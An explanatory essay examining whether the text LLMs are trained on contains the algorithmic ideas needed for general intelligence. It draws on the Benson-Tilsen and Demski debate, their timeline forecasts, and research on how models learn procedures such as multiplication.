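# Whether the training data of large language models already contains the algorithmic ideas for general intelligence

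## The question and the background it needs

Large language models are computer programs that learn from text, mostly written by people, and then produce text of their own. They answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Researchers disagree about how much a program can learn from its training text. Facts and style appear directly in the text, so it is unsurprising that a model learns them. It is much less clear whether the text also contains the methods of thinking that people used to write it.

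Some people believe that human text contains the procedures general intelligence needs, in a form that training can extract. We call this claim *the hypothesis*. Critics respond with *the omission objection*, which is that text leaves out the process of discovery, so training on text cannot teach it. For example, a mathematician publishes a proof but throws away the scratch paper, so even a model that reads every published proof never sees the work that led to them.

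General intelligence means, roughly, the ability to work out new things in any field, as people can. If the hypothesis is right, the companies that build language models already have the main ideas for it in their training data and only have to extract them. If the objection is right, the missing ideas have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from an invention nobody has made yet.

### How a language model is made

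A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a comma. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. This computation depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the model's weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, a program compares the model's prediction at each position in a passage of real text with the token the writer actually used, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text.

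*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the quantity that this procedure tries to make as large as possible:

$$\log p_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1) + \log p_\theta(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) + \dots + \log p_\theta(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Here $w_1$, $w_2$, ... are the tokens of the passage in order, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and each $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual token given the tokens before it. The logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A token assigned 90% adds about −0.1 to the sum, while one assigned 1% adds about −4.6. The formula has no term for truth or good reasoning. But a model that could follow a proof would predict its next line better than one that could not, so training might favor weights that do something like following a proof. The hypothesis depends on how far this effect extends.

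Engineers call this stage pretraining and its product a base model. *RLP* (2025) traces the objective to 1951 work by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and describes it as still standard. A base model continues documents. If given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another.

Developers therefore train the base model further. In one method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the second network scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) contrasts this use of human feedback with a more recent method, trial-and-error training in which a fixed rule compares the model's output with a reference answer. The more recent method works best on problems whose answers a program can check, such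 as a sum or a piece of code that must pass a test.

In trial-and-error training, the model gets a problem and writes intermediate text, called its chain of thought, before its final answer. A program checks the final answer and returns a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the kind of attempt that earned a reward more likely. Training now maximizes the expected value of $r(o,a)$, where $o$ is the model's attempt, $a$ is the correct answer and $r$ is the reward. Because nobody has to grade the intermediate steps, the model can learn ways of working that no person demonstrated, as long as they lead to right answers.

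*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes recent models as trained in this order, first on prediction and then with rewards. Improvements increasingly come from the training after the first stage, according to heise online's article on the *AI Safety Report 2026*, an international scientific assessment. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent speed-up in capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, and warned that it may not extend to other work. The growing role of later training makes the hypothesis harder to test by looking at a finished model, because a skill the model shows could have come from the text or from millions of rewarded attempts.

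A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but the model can still get better at something during a conversation. Given three words in an invented code and their meanings, it may decode a fourth. This improvement, called in-context learning, comes from what is in the model's input and is lost when that input is gone, whereas a person who cracks the same code may remember it a year later.

### Benson-Tilsen's argument

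Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski's *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a long written debate on the forum LessWrong, addresses the training-data question more directly than most. Both men think advanced AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about how soon it might arrive. Demski had put the chance of superhuman AI within about five years at 50% or higher, and Benson-Tilsen could not see why he was so confident.

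Benson-Tilsen has a demanding notion of general intelligence. His *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) defines it by how it gains power, which is by working out how to work things out and then using what it learns to reshape the world, as humanity has done. In the debate he adds that such a system must gain ideas "originarily", meaning that it is the source of its own grasp of them. He thinks a child forms the concept of a chair largely alone and attaches the word afterward, whereas language models copy the concept from people.

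Benson-Tilsen first claims that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, meaning general principles of how to think or learn that someone could build into a program. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* lists some that people already have, including search, probability distributions and gradient descent, which trains language models by making small changes to their weights. Benson-Tilsen argues that evolution found the ideas human minds use through a vast search with very rich feedback, in which a small genetic change could be tested by its effects over a whole lifetime of thinking. Demski agrees that general intelligence requires such ideas, but expects them to be easier to find than Benson-Tilsen does.

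Matter does not implement such ideas by default, just as steel does not form a bridge by default. Setting aside the evidence about current systems, Benson-Tilsen infers from this that general intelligence is probably a long way off, though it is hard to say how long, because people do come up with ideas when they have time. Demski rejects the inference. He asks whether the same reasoning would have shown that bridges were a long way off, and he points out that bridges become much more likely once people are trying to build them. Benson-Tilsen replies in the comments below the debate that trying is not enough, because a builder also has to understand load and steel. This is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on how much today's AI developers understand, or on whether they can succeed without understanding.

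Demski illustrates the second possibility with an architect who understands very little but might throw so many beams into a river that the pile sticks out of the water and people can drive across. Benson-Tilsen replies that the bridge would collapse under the first truck. He thinks AI developers are closer to builders who lack even an intuitive sense of gravity.

Benson-Tilsen says there is no strong body of evidence that people already have all or most of the ideas for general intelligence. Demski offers a counterexample: he can talk to his computer much as he would talk to a person. Benson-Tilsen replies with what he calls the "missing update". When a machine does something that seemed to need general intelligence, observers should think better of the machine, but they should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. He adds that the models of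 the time struggled with truly novel tasks and needed far more data than a person to learn the same thing.

Demski concedes both weaknesses but doubts that they are fundamental. He suspects that larger models and better training would reduce them. He cites the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much text as a person encounters, in which some entries reached the level of GPT-2 (2019). Benson-Tilsen is unimpressed because GPT-2 was far behind the models of 2025. Demski reasonably replies that the contestants had small budgets, so their results do not show the method's limits.

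All of this describes the models of mid-2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, models now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians checked every step by computer the next day.

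Benson-Tilsen concludes that forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive should be fairly uninformed, with probability spread over many decades and tilted somewhat toward earlier years. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the necessary ideas already exist, and does not claim to have shown that they are missing.

### Where the training data enters

That burden could be met without anyone understanding the missing ideas. If human text contains them, pretraining could put them in the model's weights.

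Benson-Tilsen anticipates two versions of this reply. The first is that a big enough network has room for a circuit that does whatever general intelligence requires. He calls this silly as an argument about real systems, because we can infer little about the circuit that training will find from the best circuit that could exist. The second is the hypothesis itself, that "maybe the core algos are in the training data well enough". He says this would be a crux, a point the disagreement depends on, and asks why anyone believes it.

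His own answer is the omission objection, that "the discovery process isn't trained." Nearly all mathematicians write little about how they think, and he names George Pólya, Jacques Hadamard and Mikhail Gromov as the exceptions. Published work is cleaned up, so readers see the leaps but mostly not the false starts and discarded combinations of ideas behind them.

Demski accepts the burden of proof and states it more precisely than Benson-Tilsen did. He has to show that a model can represent the core algorithms and that the training data favors them over the alternatives. In his words, they must be "available for selection, and selected for". He adds that the more easily a model can represent a procedure, the less strongly the data has to favor it.

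Either condition can fail while the other holds. In Demski's example of representation failing, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot match nested parentheses beyond some depth, even if it is many times the size of a human brain, while a person can keep going with effort. More training examples would not remove the limit. Selection fails when a simpler method predicts the text equally well. If a model can guess the last line of a proof from a thousand similar proofs in its training data, pretraining does not push it toward the reasoning the mathematician used, even if the network has the capacity for it.

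Demski accepts the burden of proof but does little to meet it. He grants that language models do not predict an author by simulating the author's brain. He also grants that the mind's inner language could have been so foreign to these models that capturing it would take decades of work. He does not expect this, mainly because he thinks AI research has advanced through incremental work and larger scale, without once-a-century insights. That history is evidence about how AI has progressed, but it provides little evidence about what text contains.

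Benson-Tilsen's argument also has a gap. He gives good reason to think that people seldom describe their own thinking, but their writing might still carry usable traces of it. He half admits this when he says that "emanations of emanations" do show up in the data. Some of his examples of what introspection misses are irrelevant. Nobody can feel how long the brain takes to reabsorb serotonin or to grow new connections after learning, but a program might carry out the same procedure as the brain without reproducing these physical details.

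Demski compares AI progress to water rising behind a dam, slowly at first and then fast. Benson-Tilsen replies that the recent rise came from opening another dam upstream. By this he means that models improved because developers distilled a huge stock of human writing into them, which can be done only once. Demski thinks many of the gains from that writing have yet to arrive. He also expects them to lead to another rapid rise, because models that can gather and combine everything people have already written about AI would speed up research even if they invented nothing. The hypothesis bears on this disagreement because the gains from text should fade once models have absorbed the knowledge in it, unless they also learn procedures from text that they could use to keep finding things out.

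### The forecasts

Benson-Tilsen opens the debate by reporting Demski's forecast as about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029, and later argues against a figure of 60% by 2030. Demski prefers to forecast superintelligence, a system that can do almost anything better than people can. By the end, he has lowered his probability of superintelligence before 2030 from 50% to about 30%.

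Demski arrived at the lower number by forecasting the years ahead. Pretraining alone, he reasons, can at best match what people can write in bulk. Human feedback raised that ceiling to whatever people can recognize as good, and trial-and-error training raised it again to whatever a test can check. ChatGPT brought the first of these changes to the public in 2022, and the first reasoning models brought the second in 2024. At that pace, one or two more such changes would arrive before AI systems had to take over much of the research themselves. Either those would be enough, or scaling alone would have to be enough before the money for larger training runs ran out around 2028. Demski is not sure whether this is plausible.

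The money is also why his probability is concentrated before 2030. He cites an estimate by the analyst Vladimir Nesov that the raw computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 160-fold every four years. He thinks this rate cannot last beyond 2030 without something extreme happening. But most of his forecast depends on new methods, since he would go no higher than 10% if the only change were larger training runs, 568 times bigger by July 2030.

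Benson-Tilsen gives a less than 4% chance that what the leading companies were doing would lead to general intelligence by 2030, and in the comments he puts his own figure at about 0.5% to 1%. The earlier *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next ten to fifteen years and another 40% to 45% in the 45 or so years after that, with a median around 2075. He also predicted that in the next few years language models probably would not come up on their own with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match then-current models with 300 times less training data. He later thought that 1,000 or 3,000 times would have better captured his meaning.

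These percentages are poor guides to how far either man believes the hypothesis. Demski's written crux covers any model and any training data that developers might plausibly have soon, including attempts that models generate and programs check. If he became convinced that human text lacks the ideas, he could still keep a good part of his 30%, because trial-and-error training, or researchers working with better tools, might supply them. Benson-Tilsen could less easily keep his estimate if the hypothesis gained support. He called the presence of the core algorithms in the training data a crux, and good evidence for it would undercut his claim that nobody has shown that the ideas are already available.

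## What counts as an algorithmic idea, and how a text can contain one

Benson-Tilsen and Demski argue over whether the training data contains the necessary "algorithmic ideas" without settling what would count as one. The phrase can mean several things, and whether the hypothesis is true could depend on which one is meant.

"Algorithmic idea" can mean a problem-solving procedure, a sequence of steps for reaching an answer, such as long multiplication or working backward from a goal. It can also mean a learning algorithm, a rule by which a system makes lasting changes to itself so that it does better later, as gradient descent changes a network's weights. Or it can mean a design for an AI system, such as the transformer architecture, which specifies what parts to build and how to connect them.

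A model trained on every machine learning textbook, with its weights then fixed, could explain gradient descent and write a program that uses it to train another network. Its own weights would still not change when it made a mistake. The textbooks would have given it a design for a learning algorithm and some problem-solving procedures, but no new way of learning for itself. Text can also teach a procedure without describing the system that carries it out. Millions of people multiply correctly without knowing how a brain works, and their written calculations could teach a model to multiply without revealing anything about how to build a mind.

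Benson-Tilsen moves between these meanings. He says that evolution selected ideas by how well they set up the conditions for a strong mind to grow, which describes designs and learning algorithms. But his main evidence that text omits the ideas is that mathematicians hide their false starts, which is about problem-solving. A record of every false start in mathematics might still contain no hint of how a brain learns from them.

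Demski concedes that a model can learn only a little once its training is over, so he relies more on the other two meanings. He expects models to pick up some of the habits of thought that creative work involves. He also thinks AI research has suffered from a shortage of people to build things. He says a professor's plan for a whole artificial mind can take 30 years and several generations of graduate students to implement. If he is right, a workable design may already be scattered across published papers. But engineers would have to find and build it, so the design's presence in the papers would not show that training on them makes a model more intelligent.

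### Four ways to contain long multiplication

*Process vs. Product*, a 2023 essay that makes the omission objection, uses multiplication as its example. Teachers explain the method and have children practice it, rather than showing them that 3523 × 5573 = 19,633,679 and expecting them to work out the method. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, got this product wrong in all ten of the essay's attempts.

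The question is whether a text contains the method rather than the answer. Demski points out that if human knowledge were only what people have written down, a calculator would be creative whenever it multiplied two numbers nobody had multiplied before. A text can contain the method in four ways, and each requires something different from the learner.

The text may describe the procedure:

> Multiply the top number by each digit of the bottom number, starting from the right. For each place you move to the left, put one more zero on the end of the result. Then add up the results.

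To use this, a learner must already know the times table and how to add and carry. It must also be able to turn a sentence into an action, and learning to predict the sentence does not require that. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, separate the two tasks by writing down what training minimizes in each case:

$$-\log p_\theta(s \mid c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log p_\theta(y \mid c, x)$$

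Here $s$ is the text of an instruction, $c$ is a phrase that refers to it (such as its name), $x$ is an input, and $y$ is the correct output. A model can make the first quantity small by memorizing the instruction and still do badly on the second. Demski compares the models he had used by 2025 to students who have memorized the textbook but done none of the exercises.

Cook and colleagues tested this with short arithmetic programs that they generated themselves, so that no model could have seen them before. Models that read only the code of 100 programs could rarely or never run them. The researchers then trained models first on a different 100 programs, showing both the code and 30 examples of each program at work. After this training, Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, ran the code-only programs with 37% accuracy. Reading a program's code once was now about as useful as seeing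 100 examples. Models that instead read the code of all the programs first, and then practiced on some of them, also got better at running the others. Apparently a model's weights can contain a description of a program that the model can't use until it gets some other training. Even then, the models were less reliable than when the code was in their prompt.

The text may instead show the steps:

> 3523 × 3 = 10,569
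>
> 3523 × 70 = 246,610, running total 257,179
>
> 3523 × 500 = 1,761,500, running total 2,018,679
>
> 3523 × 5,000 = 17,615,000, running total 19,633,679

This is a process trace. The learner no longer has to interpret instructions, but it has to work out from several such examples where the 70 comes from and why the next line uses 500. It also has to supply any step the writer skipped, such as the carrying, which each line above omits.

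Omitting one step from worked examples can be enough to stop a model from learning the method. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a very small model trained on worked calculations without running totals, so the model had to add as many as nine numbers at once. It scored zero on multi-digit multiplication. For 983 × 43, it got every partial product right but answered 43,992 instead of 42,269.

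A text may also give only results:

> 12 × 34 = 408
>
> 983 × 43 = 42,269
>
> 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965
>
> 3523 × 5573 = 19,633,679

A long enough list of this kind rules out almost every rule except multiplication, but the learner has to invent the steps. Some of the work is easy. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and here 3 × 3 gives 9. The middle digits are much harder. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, and call them $a_0, a_1, \dots$ and $b_0, b_1, \dots$ Column $k$ of the product then has the total

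$$t_k = u_{k-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{k} a_i\,b_{k-i}$$

where $u_{k-1}$ is the amount carried from the column before, with nothing carried into the first, and any missing digit counts as zero. The last digit of $t_k$ goes into the product, and whatever stands in front of it is carried to the next column. For the thousands digit of 3523 × 5573, the four digit products are 15, 10, 35 and 9, which add up to 69. The previous column carries 4, making 73, so the digit is 3 and the carry is 7. But the carry of 4 itself depends on six more products. A learner that sees only the list has to discover that ten multiplications, combined in one particular way, lie behind a single 3.

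Finally, the text may contain the parts of an algorithm but leave the learner to combine them. For example, one page might have the times table, another might explain that 5,573 is 5,000 + 500 + 70 + 3, a third might explain that you can multiply a sum one part at a time, and a fourth might show how to add in columns. If no page mentions long multiplication, the learner has to notice that these parts belong together and find an order in which they work.

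Models can combine some of what they have learned. Cook and colleagues found that models that had learned two programs separately could sometimes run one on the output of the other. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that coding models represent what a program does separately from the language it is written in. One adjustment to a model's internal activity made it write a given function, and another made it write in the programming language Haskell. With both adjustments at once, the model wrote that function in Haskell. In both studies, however, people had chosen the parts to combine, and Cook and colleagues gave their models a definition that named the two programs. A learner that had to invent long multiplication from a library would have to choose the parts itself.

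### Present and extractable

A procedure is present in a text if someone with enough ability and time could recover it from the text. It is extractable by a particular model if training on the text enables that model to carry it out.

Cryptography gives an extreme example of the difference. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits, and no reasonably fast program can tell a good generator's output from random noise. With unlimited computing power, you could try every key and recover the rule behind the string, but a learner with realistic computing power would find no pattern to learn.

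Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this into a measure of what a learner with limited computation can get from data. Among all the programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, they pick the one that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data $X$ using the program's predictions. A longer program lowers the total only if its predictions reduce the second term by more bits than its extra length adds to the first. The length of the program with the smallest total is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure a learner can extract within the time limit. The second term for that program measures what still looks random to the learner. For the output of a good pseudorandom generator, Finzi and colleagues prove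 that the epiplexity is close to zero and that nearly every digit looks random.

Epiplexity, the measure from Finzi and colleagues, shows that how much can be learned from a text depends on the learner as well as the text. It measures the amount of structure without identifying that structure, so it cannot settle whether text contains the ideas for general intelligence. A learner could learn entirely different things from two libraries with equal epiplexity, and Finzi and colleagues warn that a high score does not guarantee success at any particular task.

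Demski's two conditions are more useful here: some setting of the model's weights must carry out the procedure, and training must favor that procedure. Multiplication shows why the first condition alone is not enough.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers. They began with worked steps, including running totals, and removed a few more in each round until only the question and answer were left. The network reached 100% accuracy. An identical network trained on only questions and answers stayed at around 1%, as did a 12-layer network. So weights that multiply perfectly existed for the two-layer network, but training on only questions and answers never reached them.

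The failed network got about 81% of individual digits right. It learned the digits at both ends of the product but never learned four digits in between, which in 19,633,679 are 9, 6, 3 and 3. Its weights had settled where no small change would improve those digits. When Bai and colleagues added a second training goal, predicting each column's total including the carry, the two-layer network reached 99%.

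Real multiplication would have predicted the answers far better than the method the network was using, so the training objective favored multiplication, but gradient descent could not get there in small steps. For training to produce a procedure, then, it has to reward some intermediate step toward the procedure as well as the finished version.

In other cases the alternative is about as good. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law, by which gravity weakens with the square of the distance. They fitted formulas to its answers for five samples of solar systems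 and got five different laws, all nonsensical. One made the force depend on the mass of a single body and ignored distance. The model had apparently learned a collection of shortcuts that were good enough for predicting positions, and learning anything deeper would have done little to improve its predictions on the training data.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a different result by changing the learner. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so their model had to learn which positions were near each other. Liu and colleagues gave their model continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. Given a long stretch of past positions, the model fitted ellipses, as Kepler had done. When they limited its input to the most recent positions, it represented forces, as Newton had. They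 tried the short window because they already knew that Newton's laws predict a planet's next position from its last two, which leaves open whether a learner could find the right restriction when nobody knows the law. Still, different learners extracted different procedures from the same kind of data, so it makes little sense to call a procedure extractable without specifying the learner.

It also follows that writing a procedure down is neither sufficient nor necessary for a model to learn it from the text. Cook and colleagues' models read complete programs and still could not run them. A model can also learn a procedure that no author used. In one of Finzi and colleagues' experiments, a program produced sequences of symbols from a table of the probabilities that each symbol would follow each other one. The researchers showed the model only part of the table, and it learned to estimate the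 missing part from the sequence so far. The program never needed to do this because it had the whole table.

### Grammar, chess and proofs

Most English speakers can tell that "the red big car" sounds wrong, but few can say what rule it breaks. Grammar is mostly tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. Language models still learn to write fluent English from text, so text must contain more than its authors could explain. Even *Process vs. Product* accepts that a learner can pick up sentence structure from finished writing alone. So people's inability to describe how they think is not enough to support the omission objection. The results they write down must also be a poor guide to the process.

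Results are enough for learning grammar, though they were not enough for Bai and colleagues' multiplying network. One likely reason is that grammar can be learned a little at a time. Nearly every word in a text depends on it, and a model that has learned only that "the" usually comes before a noun already predicts better than one that has not. Reasoning gives feedback much less often. *Process vs. Product* cites a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once every 20 or 30 words.

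A text can show the steps of one procedure but only the results of another. A chess score, the list of moves in a game, is a process trace of the game, since anyone who knows the rules can replay it and see every position. But it isn't a trace of the players' thinking. A player may have examined a dozen lines of play before moving a bishop, and the score records only the bishop's move.

What a model learns from the score of a chess game depends on how the score is presented. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same large collection of games in two formats. In one, the moves came first and the final position followed, so a model only had to keep track of the pieces to predict the position. In the other, the position came first, so the model had to infer how the game might have reached it. The second format was harder to predict, but models trained on it learned more structure. After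 further training, the two groups were about equally good at chess puzzles, but the models that had seen the position first were much better at judging which side was ahead.

A model may also learn less about the game than its predictions suggest. Vafa and colleagues trained models on move lists from Othello, a simpler board game, and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructions often had errors but still allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real board. The models had learned as much about the position as they needed to predict legal moves.

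Like a chess score, a proof printed without its motivation lets a reader check that each step follows from earlier ones, but it does not show how to find those steps. For a learner interested in discovery, it is a result without the working. Benson-Tilsen's complaint about cleaned-up mathematics is therefore right about finding proofs but does not apply to checking them.

A learner could still try to work backward from many printed proofs to search methods that might have produced them. How hard this would be depends on the kind of problem. The model that estimated the missing part of a table did so easily because the sequence contained good evidence about it. In a companion experiment, Finzi and colleagues scrambled strings of digits with a rule that is easy to apply but hard to reverse, and hid some of the starting digits from the model. The computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially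 with the number of hidden digits. A model might recover something like a mathematician's search from enough proofs if the discarded attempts leave regular traces in the choice of lemmas and the order of steps. If they leave almost none, even a very large library of proofs might not be enough.

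## The argument that predicting text requires modeling the thinking behind it

Even if a proof shows only faint traces of the search behind it, a program that has to predict the proof can gain from using them. The main argument for the hypothesis builds on this:

1. People produce text by thinking.
2. Their thinking makes some continuations of the text likelier than others.
3. A model that predicts text better must therefore capture more of the thinking.
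4. Training keeps improving prediction.

On this argument, a model with enough training should capture the thinking behind the text, including the procedures people reason with. Few people dispute that thinking shapes text. The harder questions are whether better prediction requires capturing that thinking, and whether training goes far enough for a model to do so.

### From spelling to detective novels

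Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, describes what a model learns during training. Branwen measures the model's error in bits per character, where lower is better. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur reduces it to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

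After that, important improvements barely affect the score. If a sentence about Janelle eating ice cream continues with "he", any reader notices. But by Branwen's estimate, a model that always chose the right pronoun would beat one that chose at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering ten sentences later that a character has died improves the score by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

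Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits, more than 0.4 bits better than models that sound human for a few sentences. Branwen argues that this gap comes from everything those models get wrong, including physical causes, other people's motives and logic. A model soon learns spelling and common phrases, and then only something like reasoning can reduce its error further.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar point in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He imagined the last page of a detective novel, where the detective gathers everyone and announces the culprit's name. Predicting that name well seems to require following the clues. Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network that compresses it very well learns "some representation of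 the process that produced the text".

Sutskever was more cautious about reasoning. When Huang asked whether a model learns to reason by predicting the next word, Sutskever said that it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go, and that asking a model to think out loud helped a great deal.

Sutskever also said that models trained only on text know that red is closer to orange than to blue. He explained that visual information leaks into text slowly, but a model can read trillions of words, while a person hears about a billion in a lifetime. If reasoning leaks into text in the same way, the omission objection is about how much text a model would need. But people mention colors constantly, and they might reveal the steps of a mathematical discovery so rarely that all existing text would not be enough.

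### What the formula supports

Let $x$ be a text and $z$ the hidden thought that led someone to write it. Then

$$p(x) = \sum_z p(z)\,p(x \mid z)$$

To get the probability of a text, you take each thought a writer might have, multiply its probability by the chance that a writer with that thought would produce the text, and add up the results. A model with weights $\theta$ assigns the text its own probability, $p_\theta(x)$. Its cross-entropy loss is

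$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right]$$

The first term on the right is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second is the average penalty for the model's errors, which reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce this loss.

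Now let $c$ be the clues in a detective novel and $w$ the name on the last page. The best possible prediction is

$$p(w \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\,p(w \mid c, z)$$

where $z$ is the author's decision about who did it. Suppose there are ten suspects, and over many such novels each is equally likely to be guilty. A model that ignores the clues gives each name a probability of 10% and loses $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, on the name. Another model uses the clues to put 90% on one suspect, spreads the rest evenly and is right nine times out of ten. It loses about 0.8 bits on average, so working out what the author had in mind saves about 2.5 bits.

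So the argument is right that training favors the model that follows the clues. But in a 100,000-token novel, following them saves only 0.000025 bits per token. Branwen's slogan for this is "the last bits are deepest". A saving this small is also a reason to worry that training will use the model's capacity for something else.

A bigger problem is that two models that assign the same probabilities have the same loss, even if only one of them infers $z$. A model might predict the culprit from genre conventions, such as the murderer being the least suspicious guest. Even a model that infers $z$ may learn only the conclusion of the author's thinking. An author can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterward. To predict the name from the clues, a model needs something like the detective's deductions, but not the author's ability to invent a plot.

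Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, goes further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as 8633, 89, 97. The writer only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the next numbers, which is much harder when the primes are large. Predicting a text can therefore take more ability than writing it. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task can demand more than human intelligence. He would also be surprised if models solved it by thinking as people do.

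This counts against Demski's assumption that pretraining can at best match what people write in bulk, since the training objective keeps rewarding better prediction beyond that point. But Yudkowsky accepts that GPT obviously won't factor products of large primes. A commenter on his essay points out more generally that we can infer little from the lowest possible loss about the loss a particular system will reach.

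Branwen had similar doubts. The essay calls the prediction argument "logically impeccable" but says it never seemed convincing, because models might need more text than exists to learn to reason, or might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind, because its loss kept falling as predicted and it could do things its predecessor could not. *larger language models may disappoint you* replies that success in the limit is not enough, since we also need some idea of when a model will get close. It adds that the enthusiasts' only evidence that the next increase in scale would make models smarter was that the last one had. Models have since improved greatly, as Branwen expected, but not through prediction alone.

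The comparison with people is also shaky. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* criticizes the usual estimates of human performance and argues that models already predict text better than people do. If so, a model can beat people on average without understanding everything they understand, because it can predict thousands of routine words better than they do and still miss the murderer's name. Branwen's most careful statement of the argument avoids this problem by assuming a model that predicts as well as a person on every string, but an average loss can't show whether a model has reached that standard.

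### The primes below 100

Even perfect prediction can leave the procedure unknown. Suppose the training text is this list:

> 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29, 31, 37, 41, 43, 47, 53, 59, 61, 67, 71, 73, 79, 83, 89, 97

One program stores the 25 primes below 100 and prints them in order. Another uses trial division, checking each whole number from 2 upward and printing it if no smaller prime up to its square root divides it exactly. Both programs can give every number in the list a probability of 1, so both have a loss of zero. Only text beyond the list can distinguish them. If the next number is 101, the first program has no entry for it, but trial division still works.

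Some shortcuts work for longer. A program could store 2, 3, 5 and 7, then print every larger number that none of them divides. It would reproduce the whole list and correctly continue with 101, 103, 107, 109 and 113, but then print 121, which is 11 × 11, instead of 127. The training text has to go past 113 to rule this program out.

Some differences between methods would never show up in a list of primes, however long. The sieve of Eratosthenes starts with the whole numbers from 2 up and crosses off the larger multiples of each prime. It finds the same primes as trial division, so a model could learn the sieve from lists that people made by trial division and still always predict correctly.

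The hypothesis can still be true, because it requires text to supply procedures that work, even if the writers used different ones. The sieve would qualify, but a stored table would not, nor would the nonsensical laws of gravity that Vafa and colleagues found in their model of the planets.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a reason to expect that models will eventually learn real procedures. Branwen guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, so a table of them might be smaller than the method. For numbers below 10,000 there are 100 million, and a model that stored every sum on the internet would be far too large. Eventually the simplest model that predicts the sums is one that can add.

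Predicting text forces a model to learn the thinking behind it only if the text is varied enough that shortcuts fail and training can find the general method. Training failed to find it in Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiment. In support of the argument, the blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) says that predicting the next token requires a model to preserve all the information in the data that helps with prediction. Against it, *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), on the same blog, says that a model learns only the structure its objective needs, so if a small part of the data is enough to do well, the rest hardly matters. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) argues that this happens with ordinary prose, where a model can write fluently without a consistent picture of the situation it is describing.

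### How a model adds

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the phrase "next-token predictor" describes a model's task, not how the model does it. Researchers have to examine the model's internal computations to find that out.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable network that approximately reproduces the model's internal activity using "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They traced how these features affected each other, then checked the results by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

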